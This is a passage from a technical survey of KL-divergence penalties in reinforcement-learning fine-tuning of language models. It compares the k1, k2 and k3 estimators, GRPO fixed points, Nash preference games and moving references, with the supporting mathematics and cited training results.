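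| k2 in reward | $\frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ | 10.6 | 10.6 | Neither KL |
| k2 in loss | $-\log u$ | −4.61 | 4.61 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in reward | $u - 1 - \log u$ | 94.4 | 3.6 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in loss | $1 - u$ | −99 | 0.99 | Forward KL |

Because the reference is fixed, the gradient of $k_1 = \log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, which averages zero. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise that doesn't depend on the reference. In the reward, k1 gives the exact gradient, because the only term it omits is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$.

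**k2.** The derivative of half a square is the quantity itself times its derivative, so k2 in the loss weights $\nabla \log \pi$ by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In expectation, this is the correct gradient of the KL term, even though k2 is a biased estimator of its value.

**k3.** Differentiating $u$ gives $-u\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, and differentiating $-\log u$ gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, so the total weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is $1 - u$. This is the forward KL weight, $-u$, plus a constant that has no effect on average.

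k3 is dangerous when used in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that its expected gradient there is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. Penalising that difference rewards the policy for increasing the forward KL, which has no upper limit, so the policy can raise the objective indefinitely by driving the probability of any response that the reference gives toward zero. In the example where B has fallen to 0.0005, k3 in the reward pushes B's logit down by 0.047 (ignoring $\beta$), whereas a true reverse KL penalty would push it up slightly.

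Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, argue that the useful effect of k3 in the loss is accidental. The estimator $-\log u + \lambda(u - 1)$ has the right average for any $\lambda$, and its expected gradient in the loss is $\lambda$ times the forward KL gradient. The pull toward the reference therefore comes entirely from the $\lambda(u - 1)$ term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no pull, and a negative $\lambda$ would drive the policy away from the reference while the plotted KL remained correct on average.

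Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats k3 as a legitimate design because its average equals a version of KL for distributions that need not sum to one. Either way, the loss pulls the policy toward the reference, but not necessarily toward the reverse KL optimum. In Tang and Munos's test problem with 100 possible responses, training with k3 in the loss approached the forward KL optimum instead.

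The two weights differ little when the policy is close to the reference. Liu and colleagues point out that $1 - u$ is the first-order approximation of $-\log u$. For a token that has become 10% more likely than under the reference, $1 - u$ is 0.091 and $-\log u$ is 0.095.

Several fixes restore the missing half of the gradient. The simplest is to put the estimate in both the reward and the loss. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio equals 1, so k3's value doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, which supplies the missing term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid estimator with k3's value and k2's gradient.

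### Tokens and whole responses

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, $\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. The reverse KL over whole responses is likewise the expected sum of next-token KLs, provided that the policy itself writes the text leading up to each token. Code that differentiates each next-token KL separately still omits something, as these two gradients show:

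$$\text{sequence-level: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \text{token-level: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sequence-level gradient includes each token's effect on the divergence that follows it, whereas the token-level gradient holds the preceding text fixed and includes only the divergence at the current token.

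Suppose a policy chooses between two opening words with probability 0.5 each, as the reference does. After the first word it continues like the reference, but after the second its continuation has a KL of 3 nats from the reference. The sequence-level KL is then 1.5 nats. Its gradient with respect to the second word's logit is 0.75, so minimising it makes that word less likely and also pulls the continuation back toward the reference. A token-level penalty also pulls the continuation back, but it doesn't change the opening probabilities because they already match.

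With k1 in the reward, code that counts the penalties on all later tokens gets the sequence-level gradient. With k2 in the loss, squaring each token's log-ratio and adding the squares gives the token-level gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward, but they treat the whole response as one action, so their proof requires squaring the total log-ratio.

GRPO's k3 term works token by token. At each position, its forward KL gradient pulls the policy's next-token distribution toward the reference's, but the preceding text is still sampled from the trained policy. A true forward KL over responses would average over text sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos note that the GRPO term is therefore not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. If a policy has stopped starting proofs by induction, the penalty can raise the probability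 of the opening words, but it does nothing to preserve the later steps of such proofs because the policy no longer reaches them.

Computing k3 token by token keeps it numerically manageable because it avoids the very large weights that come from multiplying ratios over a long response. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this problem in diffusion language models, which lack the usual left-to-right token probabilities because they fill in text in flexible order. It compared all three estimators on Sudoku puzzles and found k2 the most robust.

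### Training runs with each estimator

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried k1 and k3 in each place, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each question, the model being trained wrote five answers of at most 1,024 tokens each, and every update used samples from the current policy.

| Configuration | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
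|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Unstable at some $\beta$ | Unstable except at $\beta = 0.1$ |
| k3 in reward | Full or partial collapse at every $\beta$ | Full or partial collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in loss | Stable | Stable |

For Qwen with k1 in the loss, training was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and stable at 0.05, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about the two values in between. Where training stayed stable, accuracy was similar to that of a run with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient is zero on average. In Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model at $\beta = 0.5$, the training curves with k1 in the loss and with no penalty were also almost indistinguishable. The instability in the larger models probably comes from the noise that the penalty adds to the gradient, which grows with $\beta$.

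Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, over three seeds. They tested on mathematics, the training domain, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, which were outside it. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on science, in relative terms, than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%). A shorter Qwen experiment at $\beta = 0.1$ added k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. This also beat k3 in the loss alone, and it scored highest of any configuration on the science questions.

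They conclude that configurations with unbiased gradients should be the default. The collapses support avoiding k3 in the reward, since they happened at every $\beta$ in both models. The comparison between the two stable configurations is less decisive because it holds $\beta$ fixed, and the same $\beta$ doesn't give a sequence-level reverse KL and a token-level forward KL the same strength. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose under both, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. With 0/1 rewards and a small $\beta$, the forward KL optimum also produces many more wrong answers than the reverse KL optimum.

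Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the policy's measured KL from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found that k3 in the loss and the correct reverse KL gradient gave similar curves. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly the same. The results differed when the policy was far from the reference. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL alone, k3 in the loss made little progress. The token-level reverse KL gradient did better, and the sequence-level gradient did better still, especially with noise reduction.

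The evidence conflicts on how the estimator and its placement affect the policy's entropy. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, along with steadier rewards and a policy closer to the reference. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, although k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss should both follow the gradient of the reverse KL. The experiments differed in model, $\beta$ and algorithm, and Shah and colleagues say their entropy measurements don't explain the gap in accuracy.

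### The case for token-level KL in long reasoning

Contrary to Shah and colleagues, Zhang and Ba recommend a token-level penalty in the loss for reasoning models, though they accept that the sequence-level gradient is correct for the usual objective. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a sequence-level penalty penalises an early token for divergence at all later tokens. They see little benefit in this when the reward is a reliable check of the answer.

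Noise partly supports their argument. Suppose the log-ratios of a response's tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 9.5 over 1,000 tokens and 30 over 10,000. At $\beta = 0.05$, that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.47 or 1.5 to a reward of 0 or 1. Subtracting the average penalty of other responses to the same prompt does not remove this variation. Length may therefore explain part of the disagreement, since Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in these runs.

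The direct evidence is weaker. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged accuracy over seven datasets. WARP, which uses a sequence-level KL, reached 10.6%, GRPO reached 31.2%, and Zhang and Ba's own method, which uses a token-level KL, reached 34.8%. Both WARP and Zhang and Ba's method use a moving average of the policy as the reference. But WARP and GRPO differ in more than the KL term, so the 20-point gap between them can't be attributed to the level at which the KL is applied.

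Estimators also differ in how much of the next-token distribution they cover. The methods so far use only the token that the policy sampled. Computing the exact KL at each position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 numbers for each model. Zhang and Ba compute the terms for the 32 most likely tokens exactly and estimate the rest from one extra sample, with a correction that keeps both the value and the gradient unbiased.

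Replacing k3 with this estimate of forward KL, while keeping the moving-average reference, raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Leaving out the extra sample made almost no difference (42.2%). The reverse KL version reached only 36.4%, but adding a term that shifts probability away from the most likely tokens raised it to 42.5%. In this experiment, covering more of the distribution helped considerably even without changing the direction of the KL. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* addresses the same noise with a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that is computationally feasible.

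### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the samples come from the current policy. But developers often make several updates on one large batch of responses, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by an importance weight, $w = \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, which is how likely the current policy is to write the token relative to the old one.

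*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms* points out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term. Suppose the reference and the old policy both gave a token probability 0.1, and recent updates have cut the current policy's probability to 0.01. The token makes up a tenth of the batch at that position instead of a hundredth, so its k3 gradient, already large with a coefficient of −9, counts ten times too much. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* also warns that if the tokens were not sampled from the current policy, the average k3 value is still non-negative but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

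The proposed correction multiplies k3 by $w$, and it does more than adjust for old samples. If the code also differentiates $w$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta (w\, k_3) = w\,\big[(1 - u) + (u - 1 - \log u)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi = -w \log u\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi,$$

with all quantities taken at one token. The forward KL weight has become the reverse KL weight. In the example, the token's weight is now 0.1 × (−2.30) = −0.23. The change of direction happens even when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1. Zhang and Ba therefore recommend treating $w$ as a constant when the aim is only to correct for old samples, and choosing the direction of the KL separately. With $w$ held constant, k3 keeps its forward KL gradient.

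DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses the product of $w$ and k3 for its open-weight model. It explains that k3 alone gives huge weights to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later samples. The gradient of the product is a token-level reverse KL gradient, so DeepSeek moved away from the forward KL gradient that its GRPO had popularised. The best penalty strength varies by domain, according to the report, and mathematics may do better with a weak penalty or none.

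Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, puts k2 in the loss, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the KL term. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows the advice of Shah and colleagues and puts k1 in the reward, with importance weights capped at 4.

These token-by-token weights don't correct for the fact that the older policy wrote the preceding text. A full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in a response. If each of 500 tokens had become 2% more likely, the product would be about 20,000, and a few responses would dominate the update. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) gives each token credit for the KL that follows it but still weights each token separately, which it acknowledges is an approximation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2 in the loss is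 also biased on old samples, though generally less than k1 or k3.

Shah and colleagues tested how much these biases matter when the copy of the model that generates text lags well behind the copy being trained. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of lag, with $\beta = 0.005$. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although both have biased gradients in this setting. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, the same model did best without a penalty.

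## Fixed points when the reward is relative: GRPO and preference games

The optima derived so far assume that each response's reward stays fixed as the policy changes. In GRPO, and in methods that reward a response for winning comparisons with the policy's own output, the reward changes with the policy. Training can then settle only at a policy that is optimal for the rewards it induces, so the policy appears on both sides of the fixed-point equation.

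### GRPO's stationary policies

Vojnovic and Yun derive this equation for GRPO. They leave out clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move the policy, because it has no effect near a stationary point. Let $A_\pi(y)$ be the normalised advantage that response $y$ receives on average when the rest of its group comes from $\pi$. For very large groups it is

$$A_\pi(y) = \frac{r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\sigma_\pi},$$

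where $\sigma_\pi$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. GRPO's k3 penalty has a forward KL gradient (Vojnovic and Yun call this divergence "reverse"), so the stationary policy has the form of the forward KL optimum with the advantage in place of the reward:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \frac{1}{1 - x}, \qquad x = \frac{A_\pi(y)}{\beta}$$

GRPO's factor is $1/(1-x)$, where $x$ is a response's average advantage divided by $\beta$. A true reverse KL penalty would give a factor proportional to $e^x$. At $x = 0.9$, $1/(1-x)$ is 10 and $e^x$ is about 2.5. At $x = -4$, $1/(1-x)$ is 0.2 and $e^x$ is 0.018. GRPO's factor becomes infinite at $x = 1$, so at a stationary policy, every response with nonzero probability must have an average advantage below $\beta$. A response with a larger advantage would keep gaining probability, and its advantage would shrink as it became more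 common.

Responses with equal rewards have equal advantages, so their probabilities again keep the same ratio as in the reference policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology in which a type spreads if its fitness is above average. Without a penalty, however, the correct answer with the highest starting probability in this model eventually displaces the other correct answers.

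### Two answers and the size of the group

For a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, the equation has closed-form solutions. Let $q$ be the reference's accuracy and $p$ the accuracy at the fixed point. In a group of two, the better response has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, and ties give zero. The solution is then the forward KL optimum for 0/1 rewards, the accuracy written earlier as $z_{\text{fwd}}$. As the group size grows without limit, the solution becomes

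$$p = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 q + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

Vojnovic and Yun point to $\beta = 0.04$, the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library in early 2025. With this value and a reference accuracy of 0.1, accuracy settles at 0.964 for groups of two and 0.999 for very large groups. Group sizes used in practice lie between these extremes. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derive the expected reward gradient for any group size. Balancing that gradient against the penalty gives the middle rows of the table.

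| Group size | Settled accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 1 in 28 |
| 8 | 0.986 | 1 in 72 |
| 64 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| Very large | 0.999 | 1 in 770 |

Developers mostly choose the group size based on compute and its effect on noise, but it also changes how strongly a given $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. As long as the reference is sometimes right, however rarely, the accuracy where training settles is at least $1 - \beta$ for groups of two and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for very large groups. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at values of $\beta$ such as 0.04, the result may mostly reflect the reward.

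Suppose a noisy checker accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Rad and colleagues find that, without a KL penalty, the final accuracy depends only on the sign of $t - f$. If $t > f$, accuracy eventually reaches 1 and noise only slows learning, while if $t < f$, accuracy falls to 0. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, the direction of learning changed at $t = f$.

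With a penalty, the final accuracy also depends on the amount of noise. In Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two, $\beta$ becomes $\beta/(t-f)$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a reference accuracy of 0.1, a checker that accepts 55% of right answers ($t = 0.55$) and 45% of wrong ones ($f = 0.45$) lowers the final accuracy from 0.964 to 0.66.

### How normalisation weakens the penalty

With very large groups, the fixed point is the forward KL optimum for the raw reward with an effective coefficient of $\beta\sigma_\pi$. For 0/1 rewards, $\sigma_\pi = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's accuracy, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.02 at 50% accuracy, 0.004 at 99% and 0.0014 at the fixed point in the table. As the policy concentrates on one kind of outcome, the reward term grows relative to the penalty, which allows more concentration.

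Normalisation also removes the usual link between $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO's $\beta$ is measured in standard deviations of reward per nat of KL divergence.

In the four-response example, the best forward KL optimum had a true value of 0.69 at $\beta = 1.38$. The standard deviation of the reward under that policy is about 0.48, so GRPO with large groups needs $\beta \approx 2.9$ to settle at the same policy. At $\beta \approx 1.5$, GRPO's fixed point has no higher true value than the untrained reference.

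With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so the exploit D would gain the same probability whether it scored 2 or 200. D still wins every comparison, though, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it has half of the probability. The true value peaks at 0.72, near $\beta = 1.08$.

Some GRPO implementations subtract the KL estimate from the reward before normalising. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that normalising then also divides the penalty by the standard deviation, which multiplies its gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ relative to a penalty added separately, where $p$ is the accuracy on the prompt. The factor is 2 at 50% accuracy and about 10 at 99%. The paper treats this as an error because the penalty's weight varies between prompts and over training.

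On a single prompt, however, the reward and penalty are divided by the same number, so the ordinary reverse KL optimum is still the fixed point. The policy has difficulty settling there because every response has the same penalised reward at that optimum. The divisor therefore shrinks to zero as the policy approaches, and the normalised updates do not shrink with the remaining error.

### More than one resting point

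Combining GRPO's normalised reward with a separate reverse KL penalty can produce several fixed points. Davis and Recht's result helps explain why. They show that, for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO's reward term follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a fixed increasing function of the accuracy $p$. GRPO's fixed points are therefore the stationary points of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ minus the penalty, even though each advantage depends on the current policy.

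Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this function to $p$ itself, since without a penalty both are highest at perfect accuracy. With a penalty, the choice affects where training ends. Let $\epsilon = 1 - p$ be the share of wrong answers. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the slope of the reward term grows like $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The slope of the reverse KL penalty grows only like $\beta\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the reward term is stronger close to $p = 1$. The slope of the forward KL penalty, which GRPO usually uses, grows like $\beta(1-q)/\epsilon$. This is faster than the slope of the reward term, so training with this penalty has a single fixed point below 1.

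With the reverse KL penalty, an interior fixed point satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Vojnovic and Yun show that this equation has no solution when $\beta$ is small and two when $\beta$ is large. Only the lower solution attracts nearby policies, as the sign of the derivative in their appendix shows, although they describe both as maximising the objective. The upper solution repels nearby policies, and those that start above it move toward perfect accuracy. For a reference accuracy of 0.1, the fixed points are as follows.

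| $\beta$ | Lower point (attracts) | Upper point (repels) | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.97 | Attracts |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.89 | Attracts |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | Attracts |
| Below about 0.697 | None | None | Attracts |

A small reduction in $\beta$ near 0.70 thus moves the end point of slow training from about 0.75 to 1. Under a fixed 0/1 reward, the reverse KL optimum has an accuracy of 0.32 at $\beta = 0.70$ and changes smoothly with $\beta$. Finite groups and the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation keep the reward's slope finite, so the highest fixed point is slightly below 1.

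Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies the same combination when training proceeds in rounds. Each round computes the advantages from the previous policy and then solves the penalised problem exactly, which gives

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small added constant. Mroueh proves that every fixed point has a higher accuracy than the reference, provided the reference is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Fixed points are not unique in general, and 1 is almost always one of them. The rounds converge to a given fixed point from nearby if the slope of this map there is between −1 and 1, which requires a large enough $\beta$. Otherwise the accuracy can oscillate.

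The size of the updates can decide which fixed point training reaches. At $\beta = 0.75$ and a reference accuracy of 0.1, training with small gradient steps stops at an accuracy of 0.64. Under Mroueh's recursion, the first round jumps to 0.904, just past the repelling point, and later rounds approach 1. Both procedures climb the same objective, which is 1.21 at 0.64 and 1.41 at 1, so the small steps stop at the lower maximum. Real training falls between the two procedures, because developers take several gradient steps on each batch and clipping limits the change.

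Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with $\beta = 0.1$ and groups of 16. Average accuracy on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate rose quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the original model always failed. These patterns fit the theory, but the final accuracy is not a close test of its fixed points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the recursion predicts almost perfect accuracy even on a question that the reference solves once in a million attempts. The model probably stopped far from any fixed point, because the run lasted only one pass through the training data and the test questions were not in that data.

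With more than two answers, uniqueness again depends on conditions. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that GRPO with several correct and incorrect answers converges to a unique equilibrium if a condition on slopes holds and every answer's probability stays above a fixed floor.

### Preference games

Human comparisons lead to a similar equation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. Unlike a single score per response, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences. Two policies then compete to produce the preferred response. The solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The game is symmetric, so both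 players can use the same policy.

Each player also incurs a reverse KL penalty toward the reference. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a practical reason, which is that a learned preference model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy is the ordinary reverse KL optimum, with the probability of beating that opponent as the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself:

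$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, an economics concept in which players are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

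Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for any positive $\beta$. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfied the equation. For each of them, $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is the same for every response. Subtract one condition from the other, multiply by $\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)$ and add over responses. The constants vanish because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The preference terms cancel because $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ exceeds one half by exactly as much as $\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y)$ falls short of it. That leaves

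$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \| \pi_1)\big] = 0,$$

so the two policies are identical.

Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO with groups of two has the same reward term as this game, apart from constants. The cancellation therefore applies to it too, so it has one fixed point under either direction of KL. In larger groups, dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the policy prevents the cancellation, which allows the multiple fixed points in the previous table.

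The argument also fails when the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert errors into solutions and another to detect them, with KL and entropy terms for both. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but they infer that it is unique because each player's objective is strongly concave in that player's own policy, which does not guarantee uniqueness in general. For example, if two players choose between two options and each earns 1 when their choices match, then with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.25$ there are three symmetric equilibria, in which both players choose the first option 2%, 50% or 98% of the time.

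### A cycle of three responses

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally common raters. One ranks the responses 1 > 2 > 3, another 2 > 3 > 1, and the last 3 > 1 > 2. Response 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3, because playing one response more often would favor the response that beats it.

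Suppose the reference strongly favours response 1. The equilibrium moves as the penalty weakens:

| $\beta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.089 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.132 | 0.419 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.290 | 0.372 |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Response 3 gains first because it beats the common response 1. Response 2 beats response 3 but loses to response 1, so it initially falls below its reference probability and recovers only once response 3 is common enough. In this game, weakening the penalty spreads probability out, whereas with a fixed reward it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

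### What the penalty does for convergence

A game can have an equilibrium that training never reaches. In the cycle without a penalty, a policy that favours response 1 gains by shifting to response 3, then to 2, and then back to 1.

Consider an idealised form of self-play in which each response's log-probability changes continuously at a rate equal to its penalised payoff, up to normalisation. The same cancellation as in the uniqueness proof gives

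$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi) = -\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)\big].$$

At $\beta = 0$, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium stays constant, so the policy circles the equilibrium indefinitely. With any positive $\beta$, the divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t}$.

Finite steps can overshoot. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, which is inconvenient for large language models because computing that average requires storing the past policies. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, in which the current policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference (a weighted average of log-probabilities). They prove that the latest policy itself converges, with a divergence from the equilibrium of at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps. Guaranteeing a divergence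 of at most 0.01 nats takes about 80,000 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 million at $\beta = 0.01$. This is a worst-case bound for a policy with a separate probability for each response, but it shows the trade-off between faster convergence under a stronger penalty and an equilibrium that is further from the unpenalised one.

Munos and colleagues also trained summarisation models, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. A model whose opponent gave the reference a weight of 12.5% beat the pure self-play model in 59% of comparisons. A model trained only against the reference won 21% of its comparisons with the self-play model. They did not tune each method separately, and they present these results as an illustration, not a ranking.

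### Full support and useful diversity

The reverse KL penalty guarantees that the equilibrium has full support, meaning that every response with positive probability under the reference keeps some probability. Since preferences lie between 0 and 1, that probability is at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-1/\beta}$, which is very low when $\beta$ is small. For example, if the reference gives two responses equal probability and people prefer one of them 99% of the time, the equilibrium odds in favour of the preferred response at $\beta = 0.01$ are $e^{49}$, or about $10^{21}$ to one, so in practice the other is never sampled.

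Munos and colleagues argue that the game reflects diverse preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, three groups have preferences that together form a cycle. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, the unpenalised equilibrium gives the three responses nearly equal shares, while the unpenalised reward optimum always gives the response with the slightly higher score. The game has less of an advantage when both methods use a KL penalty, because the penalty also keeps a reward-trained policy from collapsing over a tiny difference in score.

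The spread in the example also depends on the preferences forming a cycle. When one response beats every other, the unpenalised equilibrium gives only that response, even if it wins each comparison by 51 to 49, so a sizeable minority has no influence on the output. With a penalty, a 51–49 preference between two responses multiplies the reference odds by $e^{0.01/\beta}$, which is 1.1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.001$. If people are indifferent between two responses in every comparison, the responses keep their reference ratio, so the game gives the rare good answer B no advantage over A.

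A policy can also have full support and high entropy while giving its users only one idea. If the reference divides its probability among a hundred rewordings of one answer, and people like them all equally, the equilibrium preserves their proportions.

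## When the reference moves

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference acts as an anchor, which helps determine the policy that training ends at. A penalty toward a recent copy of the policy looks almost identical in code, but it sets up a trust region, which limits how far the policy moves in one round of updates. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that classical PPO usually uses the recent copy, while alignment work usually uses the fixed reference. Many recent training runs fall in between, keeping one reference for a few hundred steps and then replacing it.

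### Why a trust region leaves the optimum alone

Forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference, so the gradient of each is zero there. If the reference is always a copy of the latest policy, the two are equal when training settles, and the penalty contributes no gradient. The reward gradient must then also be zero, so any policy where trust-region training settles is also a stationary point of training on reward alone.

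The exact solution for reverse KL gives the same result. A round that starts from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has its optimum at $\pi_{\text{old}}\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised, which equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ only if all of the responses $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives have the same reward. A policy that gives only equally mediocre answers also meets this condition, but if it has even a small probability of giving a better answer, that probability grows from round to round. In the running example, the policy ends at the exploit D however large $\beta$ is, although a larger $\beta$ makes it take more rounds to get there.

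The penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* keeps the policy near the version that generated each batch. This stabilises training, but it is no reason to expect less reward hacking.

### What repeated resets do

Suppose training runs until it converges, copies the policy into the reference, and starts again with the same $\beta$. Each round multiplies the previous policy by the same exponential factor, so after $n$ rounds

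$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient $\beta/n$, so repeated resets gradually remove the pull toward the original reference unless training stops. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both derive this optimum. The table shows the four-response example with $\beta = 1$ in every round.

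| Rounds | A | B | C | D | True value | KL from the round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.004 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
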